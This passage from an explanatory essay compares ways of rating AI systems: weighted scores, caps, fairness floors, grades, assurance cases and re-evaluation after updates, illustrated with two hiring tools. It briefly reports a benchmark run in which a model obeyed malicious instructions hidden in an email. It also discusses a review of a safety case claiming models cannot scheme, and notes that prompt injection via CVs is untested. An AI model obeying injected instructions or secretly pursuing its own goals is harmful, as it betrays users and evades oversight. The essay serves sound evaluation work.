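| Execution integrity | 0.06 |

An agent that scored 0 for security and 100 on everything else would have a weighted sum of 92. To prevent this, AgentAudit caps the total at 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity is below 30. (Tool faithfulness means that the agent's answer matches the information its tools returned, and execution integrity means that it worked in the expected way.)

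The researchers tested five models on nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average score, 95.1, followed by GPT-5 with 80.6. The cap limited GPT-5's score to 30 on two tasks, one of which involved instructions an attacker had hidden in an email. These results are weak evidence about the models, because each model tried each task only once and Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the runs, including its own.

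The cap also missed some apparent failures. On the email task, AgentAudit classified Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour as "unsafe compliance", meaning the model understood a malicious instruction and followed it, but gave the run 91 points. Either the classification or the score must be misleading. Nag and colleagues say the weights still need to be calibrated with evidence.

A cap like AgentAudit's would not affect the choice between the hiring tools, because their lowest score is 55. The employer could write its own rule, such as a maximum total of 50 for any tool that scores below 60 for fairness. Tool B would then get 50 with either set of weights, and Tool A would win. But a capped tool can still beat a competitor with a lower total, so the employer should use a floor if it would never accept a fairness score below 60.

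### One grade or a profile

Buyers often want a single result. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a trade association, runs RiskRubric, which rates AI models on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation, and turns the results into a score out of 100 and a grade from A to F. The association built it after security teams described slow approvals, engineers left waiting and decisions that amounted to guesswork. A buyer comparing 40 models cannot study hundreds of results for each, and may choose by price or reputation if there is no published grade.

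A grade could also help people who will never read a test report, such as job applicants, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites two studies that found no effect of labels on trust, and a third in which labels raised trust only when a system's trustworthiness was below a certain level. All three studies measured trust, so they do not show whether labels help people choose better systems.

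With equal weights, the tools' totals differ by less than a point, and both would probably get the same grade. A profile reports each result separately, so a recruiter would know to check how Tool B treats women, and Tool B's provider would know what to fix. But readers must then weigh the results themselves, perhaps without noticing which ones they ignore.

Publishing both an overall grade and a grade for each hazard solves part of the problem. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a chatbot's overall grade as a clear summary, breaks it down by hazard, and warns readers not to rely on the benchmark alone. But neither the overall grade nor the hazard grades explain why the results justify a particular use.

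### Claims, evidence and known doubts

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes it as a hierarchy in which evidence supports specific claims, and those claims support a top claim that the system is acceptable for its intended use. Regulators in several industries encourage companies to use assurance cases when they seek certification.

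The top claim must be narrow enough to check. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends naming the system's version, its tasks, the conditions of use and the criteria for acceptable risk. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), on a simulation of UK airspace, also has separate places for assumptions and for the reasoning behind the argument.

A good case also includes reasons why its claims might be wrong, called defeaters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models were incapable of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of their own. The company listed important doubts but still expected the argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that the company neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They recommend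 that someone assess, communicate and accept the risk from any remaining doubt.

### A short case for Tool A

The claim is that version 5 of Tool A is acceptable for ranking applications for office jobs at this employer for the next six months, provided recruiters also read every application that shows a career break.

**Argument:** The tool scores at least 60 on all four properties, recruiters correct its main known failure, and its provider manages updates carefully.

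| Supporting claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It finds enough strong candidates | Test score of 80 | The recruiters who identified the strong candidates may have underrated some people |
| It treats women and men fairly | Test score of 90 | It finds 60 per cent of strong women and 90 per cent of strong men |
| Its results are stable | Test score of 75 | Harmless changes alter the result for a quarter of applicants |
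| Its reasons are accurate | Test score of 70 | Recruiters cannot tell which reasons are wrong |
| Recruiters correct its mistakes | They picked out 41 of 50 strong candidates whom the employer had moved to the bottom of the rankings | Few of the 50 had career breaks |
| The provider manages updates carefully | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The certificate may not cover Tool A |
| Hidden instructions do not change the ranking | None | Nobody has tested this |

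Test results support claims about the tool's behaviour, but only for version 5 and similar applications. The certificate supports a claim about how the provider works. The tool's legal class, "high-risk", determines which duties apply, so it is background to the case and supports no claim in the table.

The evidence does not yet justify the top claim. The employer could test the system with hidden instructions, or remove invisible text from CVs and check that the removal works. If it did neither, a named manager would have to accept the risk and explain why.

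The claim about recruiters has a less obvious weakness. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that two sound studies do not necessarily support a conclusion that combines their findings. The employer knows that Tool A misses strong women with career breaks, and that recruiters can find strong candidates at the bottom of a list. These findings do not establish that recruiters will find the women whom Tool A missed, because the recruiters' exercise included few people with career breaks. The employer needs to repeat the exercise with more of these applicants.

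Reynolds also gives a real example of a gap between evidence and claim. Companies cited the way they had built their legal research tools to advertise them as free of invented content, but researchers later found invented content in the answers to more than 17 per cent of queries.

The same mistake can also affect several rows of the table, such as recruiters underrating women when they identified the strong candidates. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against combining evidence without considering such shared weaknesses.

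The employer can check published analyses for doubts missing from the table. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) identifies eight fairness hazards in an invented hiring process. They include past inequalities reflected in job descriptions, which the table does not cover, and recruiters who rely too much on the AI system's recommendations.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends matching the evidence to the scope of the claim. Showing that a tool extracts qualifications correctly supports a claim about reading CVs, but a claim about selecting people needs evidence that the criteria relate to the job and an analysis of the effects on different groups. It also recommends checking fairness at every level, not only in one overall audit at the end.

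An assurance case takes more work than a grade, and a provider could write a persuasive one around weak evidence. But it lets a critic object to a particular row, while Tool A's score of 78.75 alone gives a critic much less to examine.

### A yes-or-no procedure for high-risk systems

Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024) adapt this approach to the EU's AI Act in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*. They borrow two concepts from self-driving cars. The "operational design domain" is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, and "behaviour competencies" are the things it must be able to do in those conditions. For Tool A, the domain might cover certain languages, CV layouts and kinds of job.

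The procedure has six steps:

1. Describe the domain and the competencies, including any restrictions on use.
2. Plan tests with faults and disturbances.
3. Prepare the scenarios and data.
4. Run the system.
5. Measure it against the EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI.
6. Build the argument and decide for or against the system.

The argument has to address how much of the domain the tests covered, what the developers know about cases where the system fails, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose the employer expects CVs in three languages and five layouts, for four kinds of job. That makes 60 combinations, so testing 45 of them would cover 75 per cent.

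This figure alone is a poor guide to harm, because the 15 untested combinations could be rare or include the most common kind of CV. Stettinger and colleagues recognise that failures may cluster in parts of the domain and call for closer study of where they occur. A hiring tool's domain is also harder to describe than a road, since applicants can present their careers in so many ways.

The yes-or-no result gives the employer a clear decision, but the employer cannot see how close it was without the argument behind it. Extending or reducing the domain or competencies requires a new certification. The authors wrote before the AI Act was final and treated the expert group's seven requirements as the Act's own, so passing their procedure would not establish legal compliance. They do not set the thresholds, and call for agreement on limits that the public can understand.

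### Who should set weights and floors

A fairness floor protects applicants, who have no say in which software the employer uses. A public authority should therefore set it, after consulting applicants as well as employers and providers. Until one does, the employer should agree on a floor with staff representatives and people from the groups most likely to lose out, get advice on discrimination law, and publish the result.

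The employer has a better claim to set the weights for tools that pass every floor, because its recruiters know whether they would benefit more from better accuracy or better explanations. In one method from the OECD handbook, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the properties, which works for up to about a dozen properties. Providers should not set the weights, because they could choose ones that favour their own products.

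The employer should make these decisions before it sees the scores. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a method for comparing countries' laws, allows custom weights only if the evaluator declares and justifies them before scoring. It also recommends showing the result with equal weights. If the employer followed this advice and gave fairness a weight of 0.1, it would also disclose that equal weights favour Tool A.

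The same framework gives no overall score if an entire category cannot be scored. If the employer added security to its list without a test for hidden instructions, it could not get an overall score by averaging the other four properties.

### Reopening the decision after an update

The employer should decide in advance which changes will reopen its choice. The AI Act's test of "substantial modification" is too narrow for this purpose, because an update can change the rankings without meeting it. For Tool A, the procedure could work like this:

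1. The provider describes each update before releasing it to the employer.
2. The employer marks every piece of evidence that the update could affect as out of date.
3. It repeats those tests on the original applications and on some recent ones.
4. It compares the results with the floors, the previous version and, to catch a gradual decline, the version it first approved.
5. A named person decides whether to keep the tool, restrict its use or return to the old version.

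If the provider does not explain what has changed, the employer should repeat all the tests.

Frequent updates make this difficult. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage. AI systems may change too quickly for people to update a case by hand, and other AI tools may select or summarise the evidence. The employer could automate the repeated tests, but someone should check any AI-written summary against a sample of the original results.

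A series of complaints, a new kind of vacancy, a change in how recruiters use the ranking or an update to the rejected tool should also reopen the decision. If Tool B's fairness score rose from 55 to 60, Tool B would just reach the floor, and its equal-weight total of 79.25 would put it ahead of Tool A, even if Tool A had not changed.
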